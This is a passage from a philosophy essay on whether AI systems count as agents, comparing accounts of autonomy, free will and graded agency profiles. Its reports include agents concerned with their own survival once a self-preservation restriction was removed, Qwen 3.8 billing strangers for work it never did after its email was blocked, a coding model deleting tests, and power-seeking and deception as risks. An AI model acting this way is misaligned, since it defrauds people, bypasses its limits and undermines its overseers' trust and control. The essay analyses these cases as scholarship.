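In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the conditions to language models and conclude that they are not autonomous agents. People and machines keep a model in existence, and its own activity neither produces nor directly affects it. Nothing is at stake for it, and its developers supplied the error function that shaped it. It partly meets the asymmetry condition, because its output becomes part of its next input, but it needs a prompt to start. Barandiaran and Almendros call it a "library-that-talks"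 and compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes to himself.

Some of these premises fit later systems less well. Barandiaran and Almendros write that models never "realize" a mistake unless someone prompts them, but a coding agent can run its own tests and revise a failed plan without a new request from its user. Reinforcement learning also changes a model's weights based on the model's own attempts, so the trained model is partly a product of what it did. Waiting for a prompt may not matter much either. List compares such systems to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for part of the year.

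None of this gives a model norms of its own. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the standards it uses come from the system. They think language models meet neither condition and that reinforcement learning comes closer. DQN, for example, continually evaluates its own play through its value estimates, but somebody else decided how to score the game. Similarly, a coding agent can run tests to find out that it has failed, but the standard came from its user.

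### Agents that can run out of money

One way to give a system something at stake is to make it pay to keep running. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six language-model agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks without assigning them any tasks. Each agent had a lasting memory, files describing itself that it could rewrite, and a budget. Every call to the language model cost money, and an agent that ran out counted as dead.

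At first, a program woke one agent every five minutes. Each waking cost a few cents, and the agent spent most of its daily budget overnight, waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote its self-description around a message that began, "To the next self who wakes up: good morning." The researchers later let the agents set the interval themselves. The agents also replaced mass posting, which had attracted little interest, with writing that only they could produce, and the project recorded its first outside income.

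Masumori and colleagues don't claim to have created artificial life. People opened the agents' accounts, repaired failures and made changes the agents requested. They had also edited a text file to remove a default instruction against self-preservation, and this may explain some of the agents' concern for survival.

The budget does make some actions good or bad for sami's continued operation. But sami dies when the money runs out only because the researchers decided that it should. Its files would stay on the disk, and someone could restart it a month later, whereas a starved bacterium decays. In Barandiaran and colleagues' full definition, each process in an agent depends on other processes in the same network and would run down without them, but a stored file doesn't run down. Sami's routine of waking, reading and rewriting does stop if nothing sustains it, so it is a little like a network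 of habits. At present, though, other people do much of the work of sustaining it. A system that earned enough to rent its own computers and hire someone to repair them would be much harder to exclude from this definition.

It is also doubtful that acting has to be tied to survival. Someone on hunger strike is acting against the needs of her metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros answer that people also maintain an identity made of habits and projects, such as being a philosopher, and that this identity generates norms too. But people do many things that matter little to who they are. Someone idly stacking pebbles on a beach is acting, even though her identity will survive if the pile falls over. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that the threat can be as slight as a tension or imbalance that involves the whole system. If that is enough, requiring self-maintenance excludes far less than it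 first seemed to.

### Endorsing one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt asked in 1971 what makes a desire a person's own. He imagined an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire. When this man takes the drug, he acts against his will. A willing addict has the same desire and is glad to have it. Frankfurt thought that because the willing addict endorses the desire, it belongs to him in a way it doesn't belong to the unwilling one.

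Christine Korsgaard makes reflection more central. A person who notices that she wants tea can ask whether this is a reason to get up. Korsgaard holds that the person acts as a rational agent when she treats the desire as a reason, on a principle she can endorse, rather than simply being moved by it. In *Korsgaard's Constitutivism Reframed*, Berdini discusses this view as part of constitutivism, a larger project that tries to derive the norms of action from what it is to be an agent.

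A language-model agent that books a ticket only because training made it do what users ask would fail this test, but so would a cat. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that doesn't care which of its desires moves it, and a wanton still acts. Elsewhere he described a spider as guiding its own movements when it walks. Korsgaard also thinks that animals act, from instinct. Frankfurt's and Korsgaard's demands distinguish people from other agents, so something can be an agent without meeting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further, saying that even beings incapable of intentional action seem able to exhibit genuine agency.

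Butlin and Dung disagree about whether a planner acts for reasons. The stronger demand goes well beyond that, and whether an AI system could meet it is a separate question. Barandiaran and Almendros describe Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises its answers against written principles, revises them and learns from the revisions. This has the form of reflection, but the criticism could be just another kind of text the model has learned to produce. It would be better evidence of endorsement if the model acted on its criticisms even when this reduced its reward. A coding model that condemns deleting tests but deletes them anyway at most resembles the unwilling addict.

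This is an old difficulty for people too. If a desire is mine only when I endorse it, something has to make the endorsement mine. If that takes a further endorsement, the same problem arises for that one, and so on without end. If the first endorsement is enough, then an attitude I may have picked up from my parents can count as mine, and it is hard to see why a model couldn't pick up an attitude of its own from its training.

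### What can be up to a machine?

In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) look for a notion of ownership that doesn't require reflection, consciousness or life. They say an agent is something that things can be "up to". It is up to a cat whether it scratches the couch but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent depends on three factors that change as it acts: what it has learned and achieved so far, the ways it can interact with the world, and its surroundings.

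On this view, an agent's first goals always come from elsewhere, either from a programmer or, metaphorically, from "mother nature", but the agent goes on to form new ones. A capuchin monkey that wants food learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone, and then starts trying to crack whatever it finds. This new goal grew out of the monkey's own history, which is also why we can guess roughly what a monkey will do but can't predict it fully.

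In 2024, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought that no language-model system in the real world met this standard. The characters in the simulated town with the Valentine's Day party did, but only inside the simulation. Coscientist, which designed and ran chemistry experiments in a real laboratory, had four fixed tools and kept no memory from one experiment to the next. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil proposed combining the town's memory with Coscientist's access to the world, and letting the system acquire new tools. OpenLife comes close to that design. Its agents keep memories for weeks, and one of their background programs writes skills they lack or asks a person for help. By van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's standard, sami is therefore a serious candidate for agency, even though it doesn't meet Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions.

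### Makers, parents and evolution

Many people will still feel that an AI system's goals belong to its makers. Evolution gave us hunger, and we still think of eating as our own action. But evolution has no purposes, so we aren't carrying out anyone else's plan when we eat, whereas an AI company does have a plan for its system.

Upbringing is a closer comparison. Suppose a couple raise their daughter to love farming because they want her to take over the farm. If they succeed, she carries out their plan, but she also farms because she wants to. List makes a similar point about responsibility. A judge doesn't ask whether defendants controlled everything that formed their characters, since nobody could pass that test.

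The comparison is less reassuring if we imagine that the parents can rewrite their daughter's desires overnight, as developers can retrain a model. She would still do what she wanted on any given day, but over the years her life would come to reflect their wishes more than anything she had learned. An ordinary daughter can discover that she hates getting up at five and move to the city. So it is better to ask whether a system's own experience can change its goals, for reasons that make sense given its other goals, than to ask where those goals came from. An agent whose goal drifts whenever someone pressures it fails this test, because the change isn't based on what it has learned about the goal.

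### Meaning that needs a reader

The word "milk" on a shopping list means milk because people use it that way. The shopper's belief that there is no milk left is about milk even if nobody interprets it. John Searle called the first kind of meaning derived intentionality and the second intrinsic, or original, intentionality. In his 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating the symbols. People outside find the answers meaningful, but the man understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

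Barandiaran and Almendros, who do not defend AI agency, warn against trusting this picture at the scale of a language model. They estimate that a person working 40 hours a week would need about 500 million years to do by hand the arithmetic GPT-3 does to summarise a short essay. It is hard to have reliable intuitions about what such a process understands as a whole.

Building on Searle, Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. Commitment in turn requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own. Keshet concludes that language models have neither, so they aren't morally responsible for anything and lack free will in the sense that matters. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake, because the reading meant nothing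 to it. Keshet thinks the same is true of a model's output.

One can accept the conclusion about responsibility and still hold that AI systems are agents. A cat that pushes a glass off the table acts, though nobody thinks it is morally responsible. The argument also relies on a notion of intrinsic intentionality that combines two ideas. The first is that a state's meaning doesn't depend on an outside interpreter. On theories that derive meaning from function, a trained network can meet this requirement, since the pattern in Othello-GPT that tracks a disc would track it even if no researcher had ever looked. The second is that the state has meaning for the subject that is in it, which is a much stronger requirement and is difficult to explain without mentioning consciousness.

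Functionalists define mental states by their causal roles. Keshet replies that matching inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it, but functionalists also care about the causes inside the system. They disagree with one another about which roles count. *AI Wellbeing* notes that someone who takes the roles from the scientific psychology of humans may deny that language agents have beliefs, whereas someone who takes the roles from everyday talk about the mind should accept that they do. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), considers the related claim that artificial agency is parasitic on human agency, and points out that even a parasitic agent would be able to act.

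### Why a dice roll isn't a decision

Keshet's title refers to the last step in producing text. A language model gives each possible next token a score $z$, and a program turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the scores affect which token the program picks. If only two tokens are possible and their scores are 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, that probability approaches 100%.

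Keshet is right that the randomness in sampling is not choice. A person who decides by rolling dice hasn't chosen more freely than one who thinks it over. But setting the temperature to 0 removes that randomness and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If there is anything like a choice, it happens earlier, when the model scores the options, so an argument about sampling can't rule it out.

Keshet's argument about that calculation rests partly on the claim that training only teaches a model to predict the next token in human text, and that sampling plays no part until training is over. This describes the first stage of training well, but reinforcement learning uses attempts that the model has sampled, and it rewards more than resemblance to human text. This doesn't show that the model recognises reasons as reasons, but it does mean that "statistical patterns" doesn't fully describe what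 shaped the model.

### List on alternatives and control

List sets three conditions for free will, and all of them could apply to a machine. The system must be an intentional agent, it must have alternative courses of action, and its intentional states must control what it does.

List argues that a computer program can have alternatives even if its random numbers are fixed, so that it will do exactly one thing in any given state. The alternatives disappear only in the full description, down to every binary operation. A description of the system as an agent leaves most of that out. "It wants a cheap seat, and believes that F7 and F8 are equally cheap" fits many detailed states, some of which lead to F7 and others to F8, so both choices are open at that level. List argues that this is the level that matters, because explaining a choice by someone's goals assumes that they had options. A choice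 can also be predictable and still be up to the person making it, as when friends know that someone will order a drink without alcohol.

However, leaving out detail creates open possibilities everywhere. If we describe a die only as "rolling", six results are open, and the die doesn't choose one. List would correctly say that a die isn't an intentional agent, but this means we rely mostly on the other two conditions to distinguish a die from something that chooses.

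Causal control is the most useful of them for research because it can be tested. For a person's mental state to control an action, List requires two counterfactuals to be true:

1. If the person did not have the mental state, they would not perform the action.
2. If the person had it in other similar circumstances, they would also perform the action.

My intention to vote "yes" controls the raising of my arm because my arm would have stayed down without that intention, and given the intention, I would have raised my arm even if I had been sitting in a different chair.

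To test this in a model, researchers could look for a pattern of activations that seems to be the ticket agent's intention to pay for seat F7. They should search several steps before the payment, so that they don't just find the command to pay. They would then remove the pattern in some runs. In others, they would add it while changing the website's layout or the wording of the page. The numbers below are invented to illustrate possible results.

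| Pays when the pattern is present, usual site | Pays when it is present, redesigned site | Pays when it is removed | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 5% | Both counterfactuals hold |
| 95% | 90% | 90% | The first fails, so something else causes the payment |
| 95% | 20% | 5% | The second fails, so the pattern works only on one page |

List also requires the intention to explain the action better than low-level details do. To check this, researchers could compare two runs in which the agent has the same intention but read differently worded requests, then swap the exact activations that carry the intention between the runs. If the agent still buys F7, the purchase depends on the intention rather than on the details that differ between the runs.

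The rhyming experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku resemble this test, since researchers suppressed a planned word in one poem and added one in others. The results are decent evidence for both counterfactuals, but only for word choice. A similar result for a purchase or a change to a program would answer Keshet much better, because it would show that the system's goals and beliefs control what it does, even if the last step is random.

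### Does an agent have to feel anything?

Barandiaran and Almendros explain what an action is by contrasting the experience of reaching for something with that of being blown towards it by the wind. They say that ChatGPT lacks the "concern or awareness" that makes an operation purposeful. Searle went further and held that a state can be intentional only if it is conscious or could become so. Davidson held that actions come from beliefs and desires. If both are right, only a being capable of consciousness can act.

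If a bacterium is an agent and feels nothing, then agency doesn't require feeling, and "concern" has to mean something like having needs. Human action also counts against at least the simplest form of the consciousness requirement. A driver absorbed in a conversation may have no conscious thought about the road, but she still brakes and changes lanes to get home. Searle could reply that she could become aware of what she is doing at any moment, but he would then have to explain why this unused ability makes the difference between braking and merely having one's foot move.

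List argues that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will, and so for the agency that free will includes. He imagines a being that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing, which would still have goals, options and control. He also imagines a passive "experience machine", which would feel things but control nothing. He grants that some researchers, such as Giulio Tononi and colleagues, connect free will with consciousness, and that the two may usually occur together in animals. He separates them partly because he prefers definitions with few built-in assumptions. His argument therefore shows that one can describe agency without mentioning experience, but it doesn't refute someone who has an independent reason to think that beliefs require experience.

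Luciano Floridi separates agency even from intelligence. He thinks that language models act successfully without understanding anything, and says that we have "liberated agency from intelligence". In earlier work, he and J. W. Sanders counted as an agent any system that initiates a change in its environment, and accepted that this definition doesn't distinguish a person from an earthquake. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), objects that "agent" then means little more than "cause". She is right, and the objection matters here because Floridi's view can look like support for AI agency. His view shows that one can use the word without implying consciousness, but it doesn't establish whether a language model acts in the way a person does and an earthquake doesn't.

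Van Lier also doubts that a chatbot succeeds without intelligence, since it needs a user who writes a good prompt and notices errors. She suggests that the agent is the person and the model together. This was reasonable for the chatbots of 2023 but is less convincing for Claude's port of Bun. An engineer supervised the port, but supervision doesn't usually stop whoever is supervised from acting.

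Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, treat agency as emerging from social interactions and depending on who is accountable to whom, and they reject the search for a property inside the system. They warn that calling a model an agent can shift blame away from the company that made it. The warning is sensible, but a company can still be responsible for what an agent does, as employers often are for what their employees do.

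### Which demands could engineers meet?

Some of these objections concern features that current systems lack but engineers know how to add. OpenLife already has lasting memory, wakes without a prompt and learns new skills. Goals that change intelligibly with experience are harder to build, but nothing about computers seems to prevent them. List's counterfactuals require experiments more than new designs.

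Those who think agency requires self-maintenance disagree about what counts as self-maintenance. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) distinguishes strong enactivists, who tie autonomy to a metabolism that produces the system itself, from "soft" ones, who accept synthetic forms of self-maintenance. A descendant of sami that paid its own running costs might satisfy the soft version. *A Matter of Time* (2026) aims to keep the computational account of how agents select among possibilities without separating it from "material self-production", and no program on an ordinary computer produces the material it runs on. Even the strong version doesn't rule out every artificial agent, because chemists have made simple cell-like systems in the laboratory, and one that fed and repaired itself would satisfy it.

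The same is true of consciousness if it depends on biology. Searle thought that a manufactured machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but he denied that running the right program would be enough. If he was right, better software alone can't make a system conscious, but a different kind of machine might be conscious.

Only the requirement that an agent's goals and meanings owe nothing to a designer would exclude every possible artefact. But suppose engineers assemble a human being cell by cell and deliberately give her a liking for tea. She fills the kettle and, when someone asks why, explains that she is thirsty. The requirement implies that she isn't acting, which is a good reason to reject it.

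## Is agency a matter of degree?

Most theories of agency sharply separate agents from everything else. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, thinks such a division is of little use for AI. On his reading, Davidson's theory excludes every AI system, because none has beliefs and desires that arise from within it. He also thinks that every AI system meets the conditions of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, although they are sceptical of this. Neither theory distinguishes a program that suggests diagnoses from a humanoid robot, so Longin proposes a scale with several steps between the two extremes.

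Measuring agency on a single scale also causes problems. *Active Inference* (2026) objects that levels of autonomy, such as those engineers use for self-driving cars, treat several quantities as one. A chess computer looks further ahead than a cat, but the cat finds its own food. To say which has more agency, we would have to decide how much each ability counts. Several philosophers therefore score the abilities separately and present a profile instead of a total.

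### Dung's five dimensions

Dung describes a system's agency by its position on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Minimal level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Ascribing goals helps to predict the system, because it seeks out or maintains certain states in many kinds of situation | It has goal-directed control |
| Autonomy | It starts acting without anyone intentionally setting it off | It also relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge, and can develop goals its designer didn't give it |
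| Efficacy | It changes a virtual environment, or a real one while a person supervises and corrects it | It acts successfully on the physical world without human help or monitoring |
| Planning | It has learned that some outcomes are worth reaching because of what they lead to | It makes coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | It has beliefs that can combine with various goals | It can also reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them |

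Dung doesn't define a minimal level of intentionality, but having beliefs comes closest to one. His high level requires more than Butlin's account of acting for reasons does.

Bacteria reach the minimal level on the first three dimensions. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, scores high on everything except efficacy. A pocket calculator scores nothing, because it gives correct answers without seeking out or maintaining any state.

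Dung still holds that something is an agent if and only if it is at least minimally goal-directed. The other four dimensions describe how it can pursue its goals. He denies that a robot that picks its movements at random is an agent, even though it starts by itself and knocks things over, because it isn't trying to achieve anything.

### Four systems scored

Dung doesn't score a thermostat or an image classifier, but his definitions are clear enough to apply to both. In the table below, the game-playing system is MuZero, which plans with a learned model. The language-model agent has tools, stored files and a task that takes days.

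| | Thermostat | Image classifier | MuZero | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Borderline: it restores the temperature after someone opens a window, but a simple rule predicts this equally well | None: it seeks out no state, like the calculator | High: it combines predicted outcomes with their estimated values | At least minimal: its task helps to predict its steps, but evidence of goal-directed control is incomplete |
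| Autonomy | Minimal at most: it switches itself on but learns nothing | None: it waits for a picture | Minimal: it keeps acting during a game and has learned to play, but can't adopt new goals | Minimal or higher: a timer can start it, and it learns through its files, but people usually set its main goal |
| Efficacy | High, if it is an agent: it heats a real room unaided | None: someone else acts on the label | Low: it affects only a game | Low or higher: it changes real programs and accounts, often under supervision |
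| Planning | None: it only reacts | None: it never prepares for a later input | Above minimal: it looks many moves ahead, but only within a game | Above minimal: it can carry out work lasting days, but sometimes loses track |
| Intentionality | None: its one reading serves one setting | None: it has no goals for beliefs to serve | Slight at most: it separates facts from values but can't reflect | Disputed: it can criticise its reasons in writing, but the criticism may not guide it |

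The thermostat does better than MuZero on efficacy and worse on everything else. Dung has a rule for such cases. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the scores of systems A and B on dimension $i$, then A has more agency than B only if

$$a_i \ge b_i \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad a_j > b_j \text{ for at least one } j$$

By this rule, MuZero has more agency than the classifier, but neither MuZero nor the thermostat has more than the other, if the thermostat is an agent at all.

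### From chatbots to agents that run for days

Dung's own ratings of language models are much lower than those in the last column because he was judging chatbots. He wrote that ChatGPT acts only when someone prompts it, that language models without additions produce only text, and that a chatbot that keeps nothing from one conversation to the next can't plan far ahead. His judgments were reasonable, but they don't fit systems with tools and memory.

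In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, Holloran (2026) describes a small computer that starts a session of Claude five times a day. In each session, the agent sorts through reported problems on eight software projects, repairs failing code and builds features that Holloran requested the night before. He then reviews the changes and decides whether to merge them. The agent needs no prompt from him to begin, but his review keeps its efficacy low on Dung's scale.

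In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the experimenters gave the model a computer, a live iPhone app, $350 and the instruction to grow the business as much as possible. The model worked for 24 hours without anyone reviewing each step, and used its tools 1,129 times. The app went from 61 users to 66, revenue stayed at zero and the balance fell to $250.50.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that the company then gave seven models $300 and a computer each for 72 hours. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8's messages, it started sending invoices instead, and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. The experimenters cancelled the invoices. Almost all the agents chose to sleep for most of the time, one for over 40 hours in a row. The agents had greater efficacy than a chatbot, but they planned poorly.

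A timer and a set of permissions account for much of the difference between a chatbot and Holloran's agent. So scores for autonomy and efficacy partly describe how someone has set a system up. This makes them more useful for predicting what the model may do in the near future than for working out what kind of thing it is.

### A profile for regulators

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed their profile for governing AI agents. They score autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality from 0 to 5. Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its environment and on what kind of environment that is. Their levels amount to a sum:

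$$E = \text{impact} + \text{environment}$$

Impact is scored 1, 2 or 3. The environment adds 0 if it is simulated, 1 if people have to carry out the system's suggestions, and 2 if it is physical. A system that can only observe gets 0 overall. AlphaGo has a small impact on a simulated game, so it scores 1 + 0 = 1. A Waymo self-driving car scores 2 for impact and 2 for its physical environment, for a total of 4.

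| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Two of these dimensions, autonomy and efficacy, have the same names as Dung's but measure different things. Dung counts learning towards autonomy, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel measure only how far a system can work without direction or oversight. A factory robot that follows a fixed program with nobody watching could score high on their scale but reach only the minimal level on his. Dung gives a chatbot no efficacy because a person has to act on its text. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it 2 out of 5 because its answers influence what people think and decide. A regulator has good reason to care about that influence, even if the chatbot does nothing by itself.

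Goal complexity overlaps with planning in Dung's account, since it rises as a system breaks goals into subgoals and balances them. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave out intentionality, because their account doesn't require mental states like ours. They add generality, the range of tasks a system can handle, which affects how many jobs it could replace and how widely its failures could spread. Generality seems to measure ability more than agency, since someone who could only play Go would still be choosing her moves.

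### Who chooses the dimensions?

Other authors have produced quite different lists. Chai and Railton list seven capacities, including representation and learning. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* lists eight dimensions, including embodiment and the coordination of earlier actions with later ones. This coordination is close to the coherence Shea asks for, which Dung does not treat as a separate dimension.

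A list can imply a definition of agency that nobody has defended. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) gives credit for spontaneous ideas and for starting contact with other people, so a person content to live alone would score lower. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) includes "preference rigidity". A system that reconsidered its goals and dropped one would presumably be less rigid, and so less of an agent in that respect. Yet the ability to reconsider its goals would raise its intentionality on Dung's list.

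Dung replies that earlier research connects each of his dimensions with agency, and that the account is useful. He leaves open whether its usefulness is evidence about what agency really is or is all we should ask for. This is a good defence of the list as a tool for comparing AI systems, but a weaker one against someone who thinks that agency requires life or consciousness. Dung assumes that artificial agents are possible, because an account that excluded them couldn't describe how AI systems differ. He also leaves consciousness out of the account, partly because it is hard to study. Those are reasons to want such an account, but they don't show that any artificial system acts.

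Chai and Railton have a better answer to the charge that any list is arbitrary. They argue that the capacities on their list form a "functional kind", meaning that they work together in a system. The system represents its options and has goals, so it can assign a value to each option, choose one and learn when the result isn't what it expected. A capacity belongs on the list if it contributes to this process. Starting conversations doesn't contribute unless that would serve one of the system's goals.

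### Is anything acting at all?

A profile may seem to leave open whether a system acts at all. A hurricane could score well on two dimensions, because it starts without a prompt and has enormous effects, although it performs no actions in the philosophers' sense. Dung excludes it by requiring minimal goal-directedness, but this requirement rests on Dennett's test. A realist who rejects that test will say that Dung has measured how a system would act if it were capable of action, without establishing that it is.

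Chai and Railton compare a sponge larva with a grain of sand. The two might follow the same path through the water, but the current carries the sand, while the larva swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva is an agent, as long as we remember how limited it is. Whether or not they are right, the larva differs in kind from the sand and in degree from a fish, and an account of agency can include both differences.

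Bent explicitly sets minimum requirements for being an agent and grades everything that meets them along further dimensions. A realist could do the same by replacing Dung's minimum with a requirement that the system have an internal state that works as a goal, while keeping the rest of his profile. The image classifier would still fail the minimum. Whether the language-model agent met it would depend on whether researchers found such a state inside it, however well it scored on efficacy.

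### Can scores be added up?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't add up their scores, and nobody should, because the ranking would depend on how each score is weighted. In their table, the Waymo car has a total of 14 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 13. If generality counts double, both have 16, and if it counts triple, Claude leads by 19 to 18.

Dung's rule avoids weights, but it leaves many pairs unranked. Of these four profiles, it ranks Claude above ChatGPT and AlphaGo, and the car above AlphaGo, but it can't rank the other three pairs. A defender of profiles can accept this, since a doctor can use a patient's eyesight and blood pressure results without adding them together.

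The numbers within a single dimension are also rough. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's sum, complete control of a simulation scores the same as a small effect on the physical world, and they describe the sum as a starting point that needs refinement. Crook calls his scores rough estimates. Measurement can help with some dimensions. For goal complexity, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using the length of the tasks a system can complete, compared with how long people take. METR (2026), an organisation that runs such tests, reports that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. But it measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

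### Different questions need different dimensions

Power-seeking means gathering resources or influence because they would help with almost any goal. Dung argues that a system must be goal-directed to do this systematically, and that autonomy, efficacy and long-term planning make it more dangerous. It is unclear whether reflection would reduce the danger, since a system that can revise its goals might be harder to control or less inclined to seek power. Low scores on these traits don't guarantee safety, because a system that can't act on the world might still deceive people who can.

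Crook's example of a harmful system, a video recommender, scores low on several of these dimensions. It acts only when someone opens the app, has no real body and can't reflect. But it learns which videos will keep a particular person watching, even if she had decided to spend less time on her phone. People recognise agents largely by their bodies and how they move, so she may not realise that something is working against her plans. To predict this harm, we need to know how well the system learns and adapts. Its low autonomy gives us little reason to expect less harm.

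Responsibility depends on other features. Tollon (2023), in *Artificial Systems*, thinks agency is something we ascribe, and that we are interested in whether the agent is responsible for what it does. This ties agency too closely to responsibility, since cats act without being morally responsible. Blame seems to require something like Dung's high level of intentionality, perhaps together with the commitment Keshet demands.

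*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) separates legal agency from moral agency, so that a system could have the first without the second. The distinction matters most when a system chooses its own means to a goal, because it can then be hard to trace an action to a particular person. The experimenters told Qwen to make money, for example, and it chose to do so with false invoices. A court could require an AI system to carry insurance without deciding that it understands fraud. Autonomy and efficacy also matter, because they help to show who could have prevented the harm. Holloran approves each change before it takes effect and so could stop a harmful one, but nobody approved the invoices.

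A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. On the dominant view this depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, also consider "robust agency", which might be enough without it. They distinguish three levels:

- An intentional agent pursues goals by means of beliefs, desires and intentions.
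- A reflective agent can also endorse or reject those states.
- A rational agent can also assess whether it has good reason for them.

Long and colleagues think there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, robustly agentic or both, and they want companies to start assessing systems for each. A thermostat is an agent only in a broader sense that has no implications for moral status.

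These levels correspond most closely to what Dung calls intentionality. He mentions the view that when a being endorses its interests, it comes to care about them, and they may then matter morally. Planning could affect how much is at stake, since death frustrates long-term goals. Efficacy seems morally irrelevant, because a patient with locked-in syndrome matters as much as anyone else.

Critics reply that if a system feels nothing, it is hard to see how frustrating its goals could be bad for it. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* reports that Veit defends a sentience requirement, and that Fanciullo disputes applying the leading theories of welfare to current language agents. The disagreement is about what matters morally, so a more accurate profile won't settle it. But a bank can still treat its invoicing system as an agent when predicting what the system will do next, even if the system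 deserves no blame for the invoices and isn't wronged by being shut down.
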